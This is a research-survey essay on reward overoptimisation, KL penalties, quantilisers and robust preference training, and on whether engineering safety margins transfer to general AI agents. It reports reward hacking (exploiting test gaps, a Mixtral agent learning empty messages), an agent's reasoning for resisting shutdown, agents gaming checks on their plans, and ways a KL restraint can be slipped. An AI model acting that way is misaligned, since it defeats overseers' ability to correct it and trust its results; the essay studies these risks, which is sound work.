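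These figures describe the peak of each curve, which the researchers located using the gold score. A developer who cannot see the gold score may stop too early or too late, and so achieve less than these figures suggest.

### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues also trained models with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early, so it could prevent a drop in that score by keeping the model close to its starting point. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore used no KL penalty in their other experiments, although they warn that the penalty's effects may depend on the training settings.

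*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change". Suppose the original model exploits a flaw in the reward in 0.1% of its answers. A KL divergence of 0.1 lets that share rise to at most 3.7%, but a divergence of 5 lets it reach about 80%. Best-of-400 sampling also has a KL divergence of 5, but it exploits the flaw at most a third of the time, because only a third of 400-answer samples contain an answer that exploits it. The same divergence can therefore allow very different amounts of harm, and it can also reflect very different amounts of progress. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

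The heavy-tailed errors described in the previous section are more dangerous, because a policy can then score arbitrarily highly at almost no KL divergence. In *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result about the correlation between measure and goal: the tail of the gap between them determines whether strong selection on the measure becomes useless or harmful.

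Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in existing reward models. To estimate how quickly extreme scores become rare, they adapted a method that searches for high-scoring text. The results were consistent with light tails, so the catastrophic case remains a theoretical possibility for models like those they measured, though future reward sources may differ. If errors are light-tailed and also independent of the true score, loosening the KL penalty keeps raising the true score. But light tails alone are not enough for safety, since the gold score in Gao's experiments fell anyway, probably because the errors depended on the kind of answer.

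### Several reward models, or a fresh one

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In a set-up like Gao's with 25% of the labels wrong, the two cautious rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved final performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

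*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the three rules are versions of the adjusted reward from the previous section, −λ ln E[exp(−score/λ)], where a smaller λ means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. A very large λ gives the average, 1.2, and a λ near zero gives the lowest score, −2. At λ = 1, the adjusted reward is −0.46.

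The variance rule matches the formula exactly if the scores are normally distributed and the penalty is the variance divided by 2λ. Otherwise it can penalise an answer too heavily. At λ = 0.25, it scores this answer at −3.9, below all ten models' scores, while the exact formula gives −1.6. A small ensemble also measures disagreement poorly. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of its true value.

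Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. If every reward model in the ensemble prefers long answers, even the lowest score will be too high for a long, bad answer. An ensemble therefore delays the loss but does not limit its size. The lowest-score rule can also do worse than a simple average if the ensemble is small or its models are too similar, because it uses only one score.

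Fresh comparisons can correct some shared errors, because people judge the kinds of answers that the optimised model now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. At the point where the score would peak without retraining, four rounds would more than double the gain. The formula cannot hold for very large k, and each retraining requires more human labour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining among the main current remedies, along with penalising uncertain scores and merging several models into one.

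### Limiting where an agent goes

For agents that act over many steps, a penalty on individual actions can miss a large change in behaviour. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and begins at a junction. The reference policy turns towards a dangerous area 1% of the time and then stays there for the rest of the run. An agent that turns that way half the time raises the share of time spent in the dangerous area from 1% to 50%, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.6 at the junction and zero afterwards, an average of 0.0016 per step.

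*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) therefore penalises the difference in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It uses the χ² divergence, which is based on the average squared ratio of visits. In the example, this average rises from 1 to about 25, so the turn incurs a large penalty. The paper bounds the loss of true reward if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. In four test settings, including language model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

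When a chatbot writes a single answer, the KL penalties on its words already add up to the KL divergence of the whole answer. Any advantage in this setting comes from the squared ratio, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. In either case, the agent gives up even real improvements if they would take it to states the reference policy rarely visits.

### Safer versions of best-of-n

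Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, report that developers use best-of-n and related methods widely when training leading models. They also prove how it can go wrong. Suppose true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the original model's answers. Let C measure how much more likely a good policy makes its answers than the original model does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

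C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks because more attempts are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because an answer can become up to n times as likely as before, so the average squared error can be up to n times as large. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the second term is 1, which is the whole range of possible scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some combinations of model and reward, the shortfall does grow in this way.

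Their alternative uses the χ² divergence as a penalty. It gives no probability to answers that score below a cut-off. Above the cut-off, it multiplies each answer's original probability by

(score − cut-off)/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. This multiplier rises in a straight line, while a KL penalty leads to one that rises exponentially. With β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely, compared with up to 22,000 times under a KL penalty of the same strength.

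The shortfall is then at most about ε√C + βC + ε²/β. In the example, the best β makes each term about 0.03. Once n is large enough for the method to work, this bound does not depend on n, so drawing more answers cannot push the shortfall above it. The method thus limits the loss, provided that the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers is small.

The bound helped most when the reward model was poor. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with up to 8,192 attempts per question. With the smallest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single attempt, while the pessimistic version raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, ordinary best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic version by 12.4%. Across all twelve combinations of three benchmarks and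 four reward models, the pessimistic version did better in eight and was never more than one point behind. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the pessimistic version had an advantage because the researchers tuned β but kept n fixed.

#### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

The χ² penalty treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises it as too conservative for this reason and instead lowers the scores of individual answers. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the score.

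The researchers trained this network only on GSM8K and tested it on three benchmarks with a small Llama model. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
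| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

In these tests, the penalty raised both the peak and the final accuracy. But accuracy still fell after the peak, by 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard. The method reduces and delays the decline, and its only guarantee is for a simplified linear model. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer would have worked better.

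The penalty uses familiarity as a proxy for correctness. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. But a common mistake in the right format would look familiar and avoid the penalty, and a correct answer to a problem that the model rarely solves might look unfamiliar and be penalised.

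#### Finding the peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model unchanged and look for the right amount of optimisation. They prove that, for best-of-n and several similar methods, the average true score either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction once. A developer with some true scores can therefore find the peak with a simple numerical search.

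Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 5% are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average true value of

n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

The average is 0.45 for one answer, rises to 0.62 for four and drops to 0.07 for fifty. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 31% would average 0.69. It does better because it avoids the weakest answers without favouring the very top ones.

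Soft best-of-n also favours high-scoring answers less strongly than ordinary best-of-n. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a second experiment with trained reward models, the tuned methods reached the peak true score without the later fall. Where a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

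Tuning the hedge requires a sample of true scores, which might come from a slower and more capable model. The tuned setting is reliable only while new prompts resemble those in the sample. If the more capable model makes the same errors as the proxy, the search will select the wrong setting.

### Robust training on preferences

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy P multiplies each answer's original probability p by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Taking logarithms gives

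r = β ln(P/p) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the scores in the preference formula with β ln(P/p) and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The same rise and fall occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

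One reason is that DPO treats its implied scores as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two answers, one with a slightly higher but far more uncertain score. Ordinary DPO favours that answer, while a pessimistic version would favour the one with the more certain score. Earlier pessimistic versions required some information about how the compared answers had been produced, but the 2026 method does not.

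Other researchers have applied distributionally robust optimisation to the comparisons themselves. They minimise the DPO loss under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein or KL ball around the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) compared these methods on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers:

| Training method | Win rate, 1-billion-parameter model | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter model |
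|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO with a Wasserstein ball | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| DPO with a KL ball | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL, without robustness | 73.8% | 75.0% |

The robust versions of DPO gained 1.3 to 2.5 points, with margins of error of about 1.4 to 1.6 points on each figure. Switching to REBEL, another training method, helped about as much as adding robustness to DPO. The reported gains from robust versions of REBEL were larger. None of the robust versions lowered the win rate in this comparison.

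Researchers have since tried to fit the ambiguity set more closely to the likely errors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty only about which answer people prefer, to avoid the excessive caution of earlier methods. *TPO* (2026) covers changes between training and use in the groups of people, their prompts and their preferences.

These methods limit the average loss on comparisons if the population shifts within the set, but only approximately, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. They do not limit the harm from an objective that is wrong everywhere. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that preference labels can be systematically wrong, that the distance used to define a Wasserstein ball may not match what people consider similar, and that caution can lower average performance.

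### Training on answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to improve reasoning. The dominant algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, combines the reward with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. But in separate 2025 papers, Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues advocated dropping the penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, since a model has to diverge far from the original to learn to reason at length.

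Mistral removed the penalty when it trained Magistral, its 2025 reasoning model. According to its report, the model moved far from its starting point anyway, and keeping a copy of the original for comparison was not worth the extra computation. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model states that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) still includes the penalty, with an adjustable weight, in the general objective for this kind of training. These sources do not establish whether the developers of the leading closed models use it.

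A reliable checker weakens the original case for the penalty, which was that a learned score becomes inaccurate on unusual answers. But even a very weak penalty can greatly change the optimum. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the original model passes with probability q. The best penalised policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, at most 1/q. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy approaches a quantiliser that samples only passing answers, in the same proportions as the original model.

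For example, suppose the original model solves a programming task honestly 20% of the time and passes by exploiting a gap in the tests 0.2% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, the best policy exploits the gap in about 1% of its answers. Without the penalty, a policy that always exploits the gap scores as well as one that always solves the task honestly, so the outcome depends on the details of training. Even with the penalty, training may not reach the best policy, especially if the penalty is too weak to influence training much.

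Developers who drop the penalty usually still limit each training step. Most commonly, training stops rewarding increases in an answer's probability once it has risen by more than a set amount, such as 20%, since the previous version of the model. This keeps training stable, but ten increases of 20% still make an answer about six times as likely. Gao and colleagues observed that such a limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

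The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the check covers nearly everything that matters, as with the numerical answer to a mathematics problem. It is weaker for software, where tests cover only part of what users want. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that two answers can earn the same reward without being equally correct. A KL penalty does not distinguish them either, but it can keep an exploit rare if the original model seldom uses it and the new model stays close to the original.

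## Does the engineering record carry over to general AI agents?

The engineering record gives AI developers some reason for optimism. Grid operators, aircraft designers and radiotherapy planners all depend on powerful optimisation, and all of them add safeguards to it. The resulting losses are often small. Protecting the NETLIB plans against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%, and protecting the Polish grid against overloads raised costs by less than 1%. The underlying problem is also similar. An AI agent that compares many plans by a noisy score overestimates the winner for the same reason that a factory does, and a quantiliser is the exact solution to a robust optimisation problem.

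A model forest illustrates how little a hedge can reduce performance. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a planner who decides where to plant trees on a grid. A spark then lands, with some places more likely than others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid still covered by trees after the fire. Dense random planting has a low yield because one fire can cross the whole forest. A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can leave firebreaks and achieve a yield above 0.9.

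The forest with the highest average yield still has a disastrous fire now and then. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) therefore replaced the yield with the objective (1 − s)ᵅ/α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. Setting α = 1 gives the original objective. With α = −3, losing 80% of the forest counts 34 times as much as losing 40%, instead of twice as much. In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with α = −3, and to 0.888 with α = −5. Very large fires became much rarer. Newman and colleagues add that the drop in average yield could be larger in other models.

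An AI developer would have little reason to refuse similar protection if it meant giving up a similar amount of performance. But a general AI agent, which can take on almost any task, differs from a forest plan in ways that affect both the protection and the performance given up for it.

### How learning can remove an agent's caution

A hedge covers only the errors inside its set, and an agent's set can shrink while a serious error remains. Yudkowsky's argument for this appears in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It separates three objectives:

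- V is what people want.
- T is the formal target that the designers give the agent, in the hope that it means V.
- U is the agent's current estimate of T.

The gap between U and T is an estimation error, and the gap between T and V is a specification error. An agent that is unsure of T will avoid plans that are bad by V only while it happens to be unsure about the right things.

Suppose plan A is worth 100 under target T and −1,000 under target U, while plan B is worth 60 under both. An agent that guards against the worst case chooses B. It then learns that its designers wrote down T, so it switches to A. If people's values match U, the agent has gone from a plan worth 60 to one worth −1,000, even though everything it learned was true. In the terms of robust optimisation, the uncertainty set has shrunk to the single point T, and the robust problem has become the nominal problem for T.

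Arbital's own example is more extreme. The designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that the best outcome under that definition is to give everyone heroin, and people's objections no longer tell it anything new about T.

Planners who use distributionally robust optimisation usually want their ambiguity sets to shrink as data arrive, which is reasonable because the data come from the demand or returns they care about. An agent's data may be equally good evidence about T but provide no information about the gap between T and V.

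#### Deferring to people

The same argument applies to an agent that lets people switch it off because they know its target better than it does. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the difficulty. Suppose two targets are equally likely, and a compromise between them would score 50. People know the right target and would score 60 if they took over, so the agent prefers shutting down to compromising. But the agent would score 90 if it could avoid the shutdown, find out the right target and pursue it. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns which target is right.

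Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI can learn which colour that is, but it has no uncertainty about whether people want the paperclips.

Defenders of this kind of uncertainty reply that the starting assumptions are at fault. If the agent gives some probability to people's true values and reasons well, it will learn those values, and people lose little when it stops deferring. This fairly answers the claim that learning itself is the problem, but it requires the designers to include the right objective among the possibilities, and a specification error is a failure to do that. The defenders have a stronger case when they say that uncertainty can help while the agent still has a lot to learn.

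Designers could also try to make the agent's uncertainty about its target permanent. Arbital objects that an agent that can never learn about its target has no reason to listen to people either. Very broad uncertainty might stop the agent from acting at all, and its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe.

A quantiliser's protection does not fade in this way, because the cap of 1/q applies whatever the agent has learned about T. The cap limits harm as measured by V, provided that the base distribution is safe by that measure. Mild optimisation therefore has an advantage over relying only on the agent's own doubts to keep it cautious. In January 2023, Gillen proposed choosing q from the measured reliability of the proxy, but this gives up part of the advantage if the reliability test uses the same flawed judgements as the target. Gillen has since said that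 most of their writing from before mid-2023 does not represent their current views on how difficult alignment is.

### When the search finds the flaw in the hedge

Robust planners optimise the hedged problem as hard as they would have optimised the nominal one. In the forest model, the expected fire loss per unit of area is ps, where p is the local chance of a spark and s is the area of the surrounding patch. The cost of firebreaks per unit of area is proportional to 1/√s, because larger patches have less edge for their size. The total is lowest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), so the best patch is 100 times as large where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

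The largest patches are thus where the planner believes sparks are rarest. If that belief is wrong, the fires there are enormous. A single tree in a firebreak can also let a fire through to the next patch. Carlson and Doyle call such designs robust to the uncertainty they were built for but "hypersensitive" to design flaws and surprises. They note that engineers often respond by accepting less than the peak yield. Newman and colleagues conjecture that risk aversion would also help with these surprises, because it makes the largest patches smaller, but they did not test this.

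Correcting estimates has a similar weakness. Arbital describes five actions worth $10 each, with an error of $2 in their estimates, and five that lose $20 each, with an error of $100. A Bayesian correction normally protects the agent by heavily discounting the five noisy estimates. But if someone has recorded the error of one bad action as $2 instead of $100, the correction leaves that action's estimate almost unchanged, and the agent will choose it more than a third of the time. A search over more actions would encounter more of these mistakes.

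Basak and Shapiro's investor behaves the same way, insuring against losses in all but the worst 1% of markets. The question for AI is whether a strong agent would find similar gaps in the restraints that developers use.

#### A gap in the KL penalty

The usual restraint is a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a base model, which is only a prediction of what people would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences of relying on such a prediction. Training the base model (the imitator) to predict trusted people (the demonstrators) keeps KL(demonstrators‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(agent‖demonstrators).

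Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action and the imitator takes it with 1% probability. The imitator's error, measured in the first way, is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators.

Even an ideal imitator makes errors of this kind in unfamiliar situations, because it has no data that would rule the action out. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives simpler models more weight. A model that takes n bits to write down gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The argument has four steps:

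1. Take any model of the demonstrators, and some simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues a near-maximal reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, its weight is at least about 2^(−Δ) times that of the first model.
3. Since the two models agree about everything that has happened so far, no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
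4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch in behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). The agent can make the switch at a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, however long it then goes on acting.

If Δ is 50 bits, the divergence is about 35 in the natural-logarithm units used so far. Over a million actions, that averages 0.000035 per action, which a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice. Collecting more data does little to help, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened rises more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

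They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the base model. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. These tended to produce empty replies, which the scoring model rated as neutral, giving the agents half of the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and above the agent with a budget of 10 in 85%. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget.

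The experiment was small, with three agents at a budget of 20 and four at a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward. The experiment also does not test the theorem's assumption that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe, because the agents' silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. Mixtral is weak by 2026 standards, and a more accurate base model might give such behaviour a lower probability. But the theorem suggests that better prediction alone will not remove the problem in new situations.

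A cap on the probability ratio gives more protection here than a KL budget, as it does with rare, very large errors. But the cap only limits the agent's probabilities relative to the imitator's, so it cannot ensure that the agent never does what the demonstrators would never do.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget cannot take it. These minimum probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. As long as one of the plausible models correctly describes the demonstrators, an agent that stays within its KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to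 the demonstrators.

This remedy is worst-case optimisation over an ambiguity set of imitators, so the engineers' approach carries over. Its drawbacks carry over too, since the agent sometimes has to stop and ask, and staying close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues did not know of a practical way to build such an imitator. They were reluctant to rely on a small ensemble of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the model that mattered.

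#### Does mild optimisation solve the problem or only reduce it?

Some critics argue that mild optimisation only weakens the bias towards overestimated plans, because any preference for higher scores favours plans whose scores are too high by mistake. Arbital gives a more hopeful assessment, describing mild optimisation as a possible "direct attack on the central difficulty", but warns that a search could also exploit a loophole in the definition of mildness.

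A quantiliser favours overestimated actions, but the limit on its expected hidden cost stays the same however many plans it can compare. A maximiser has no such limit, and its hidden cost can keep growing as its search widens.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm people can tolerate, since even a small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. It also depends on the proxy's errors. Thomas explains in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that strong optimisation is much riskier when these errors have heavy tails. Engineers can often check for heavy tails by measuring the errors, but designers of general agents usually cannot do this for plans that nobody has tried.

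### Choices that nobody listed

The drug company's solver can only return four numbers, which are amounts to buy and amounts to make. Wrong data can make those numbers costly, but the solver cannot bribe a supplier or mislead the accountant, because no variable in the program represents those actions.

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, as a tool that shows people a plan and leaves the decision to them. Yudkowsky's reply, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, points out how limited the route-finding problem is. The program has a map in which every road has a known length, and standard algorithms search it. Some fast algorithms don't guarantee the shortest route, only one that is at most, say, 20% longer. This is a mild form of optimisation with a known limit on how much worse the result can be, and it is safe largely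 because the program can only output routes.

General planning is different because the planner has to invent its options. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. An AI system that could do this by itself would have to do original research and write new software. Its designers could not list those steps in advance, so they could not attach a safety margin to each one.

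Asking a person to approve the plan helps less as plans become harder to understand. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but a biologist given a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer may be unable to tell whether the protein will fold as promised. Requiring the plan to be understandable creates another proxy. In one example from the discussion, an AI that has to find the cheapest way to get rid of someone's disease convinces the patient that death is certain and close, and the patient's suicide ends the disease at no cost.

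Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, attributes the danger to variables that the objective leaves out. Many such variables are harmless in an industrial problem because the solver has no control over them. The drug company's program ignores the hospital's car park, but it can't change the car park either. An agent with access to a computer and a bank account can change far more of the world, so far more omissions matter. One commenter on Gillen's post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* describes an AI agent in the game Minecraft that was supposed to collect wood and took it from someone's house, because nobody had thought to exclude houses as a source.

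Delegation is another unlisted choice. As powerful AI tools become common, people routinely hand tasks to them, so a quantiliser's base distribution contains more of the actions that its cap was supposed to keep rare.

#### Plans that affect their own tests

Engineers test a wing by bending it until it breaks, and the wing does nothing to influence the result. Gillen considers how to test an AI agent's plans in a similar way. The designers describe their goal in several overlapping ways and withhold some of the descriptions from the agent. If they want coffee, they might tell the agent only that a hot cup should be on the desk within five minutes. They then check that the plan uses the kitchen kettle, makes no loud noise and leaves the number of people in the house unchanged. A plan that passes these checks but has not been optimised for them is probably not exploiting a loophole.

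This is the same idea as testing a statistical model on new data, and it has the same weakness. If designers keep rewriting the goal until a plan passes, they gradually fit the goal to the checks. A larger problem is that an agent that knows about the checks may treat them as an obstacle. Gillen proposes making the goal conditional, so that the agent pursues the coffee only if the stated goal is correct and shuts down otherwise. The agent would then treat the goal's correctness as a fact to discover, much as a patient wants an accurate medical test. This requires the designers to generate the test plan without any information about the checks reaching the planning process. Gillen thinks this is feasible but has not demonstrated it.

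Another objection is that a check for unexpected plans will also block some of the clever, unexpected solutions people want from agents. Gillen replies that only harmful plans exploit a gap between the stated goal and what people want. Checks that test only for things people really want would let the clever solutions through. But designers often cannot tell in advance whether they care about the kettle or merely expected the agent to use it.

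Human institutions face this problem too. Arbital gives the example of a rule that banks must hold 3% of their assets in reserve, which accountants get around by finding ways to make more things count as reserves. The record of safeguards on banks and traders is therefore a better guide to capable AI agents than the record of safeguards on beams, and it is much less encouraging.

#### Two limits to the contrast

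Engineering design is itself partly open-ended. Leon Moisseiff came up with the shallow girders at Tacoma Narrows himself rather than picking them from a fixed list of options. Most engineers still design safe bridges with rules that cover only the known loads, because they want the bridge to stand up and other engineers with the same aim check their work. The rules depend on the good judgement of the people who apply them. An AI agent would need a similar concern for what the rules leave out, and alignment researchers are trying to find out whether AI agents have it.

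AI developers can also build narrower systems. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* observes that most software acts without asking permission, including the programs that manage a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mixture. These programs are safe because they can do so little. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes systems ranging from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by funding research and building a mining empire. It argues that many systems could make a desirable outcome far more likely without behaving much like maximisers. An AI system that can only reorder stock from approved suppliers, up to a spending limit, is similar to the drug company's solver, so the engineers' methods should work for it.

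### Where margins can come from experience

Engineers usually set a margin, watch what fails and adjust the margin. The aircraft factor came from aeroplanes that were already flying safely, and launch systems became more reliable as engineers fixed the cause of each failure. An AI developer can do the same when failures are frequent enough to count, easy to recognise and possible to repair.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A company whose AI system answers 100,000 routine customer questions a day can collect that many in less than a day. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no observed failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below two in 10,000.

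Coding assistants can also build up a useful record, as long as tests and reviewers catch mistakes before release and engineers can undo the rest. Self-driving cars are a harder case because, although developers can count accidents per mile, Cohen and colleagues mention that unprecedented road conditions keep turning up even with enormous datasets. An agent that runs a company for a year is harder still, because nobody can run it 30,000 times under comparable conditions, its worst mistakes may be impossible to reverse, and some may stay hidden for years.

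Developers also often replace their models within months. For rockets, Benjamin and colleagues would drop the extra margin for unknown risks only after 125 flights with a stable record. A new AI model has to build part of its record again, although developers can carry over some lessons and tests from the old one. If an agent can recognise a test, a long record of good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

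The response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Another commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* argues that the institution should respond seriously to a failure, for example by replacing whoever was in charge of the specification and starting again. The commenter compares this with Richard Feynman's 1986 report on the Space Shuttle's reliability, which praised the Shuttle's software team, where a separate group looked for errors and engineers carefully traced the origin of each one. A developer that adjusts the agent until it passes would lose most of the check's benefit.

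Stronger AI does not automatically produce better records. The podcast host Tom Reed argues that even fully automated AI research will run short of feedback from the world. A data centre of AI researchers working in isolation would improve mainly on its own measures, which Reed calls a "Goodhart Singularity". This is a forecast, and feedback is plentiful in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Feedback is much scarcer on questions such as whether an agent's business plan will do hidden damage over ten years.

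#### How competition reduces margins

A safety margin visibly limits performance every day, but its benefit appears only when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer gains one point on a benchmark each time it halves q. Each halving doubles the limit on hidden harm, which may seem acceptable for a better product, but ten halvings raise the limit by a factor of 1,024 for a gain of ten points. If the harm is rare, customers and rivals will see the higher score long before anyone notices the harm.

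Engineers face the same pressure. Operators of chemical plants use better thermometers to run closer to the limit, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge saved money by making it less stiff. But aviation law requires every maker of large aircraft to use a safety factor of 1.5, so no company can gain an advantage by using 1.3. Regulators have no comparable number to require for general AI agents. A value of q means little without a base distribution, and a KL budget that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. Regulators could more easily require the practices that produce good margins, such as independent testing and reporting failures.

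### Two explanations for why industry hedges

One explanation of the engineers' restraint is that maximisers are hard to build well. If so, we can learn little from industry's experience about what happens when someone succeeds. The other explanation is that maximisers are easy to build, but engineers do not trust the numbers they would have to put into them.

The first explanation has some support. Yudkowsky points out that no planner finds the true optimum of a general problem, so a planner's answers depend on its search method as well as its goal. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that the difficulty lies in the goal. A maximising agent is usually described as having a function that assigns a consistent value to any state of the world. It argues that nobody can build such a function by hand for complex goals in complex environments, so an agent would have to learn an approximation.

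For the engineering problems, however, the second explanation fits better. Solvers can find the exact optimum of a linear program such as PILOT4, but planners still decline to use that optimum. Robust planners use faster computers to solve larger hedged problems, whereas they would drop their margins if they hedged only because optimisation was difficult. The margins shrink when the information improves, as when NASA accepted lower safety factors for spacecraft whose loads it could control, or when a plant buys a better thermometer.

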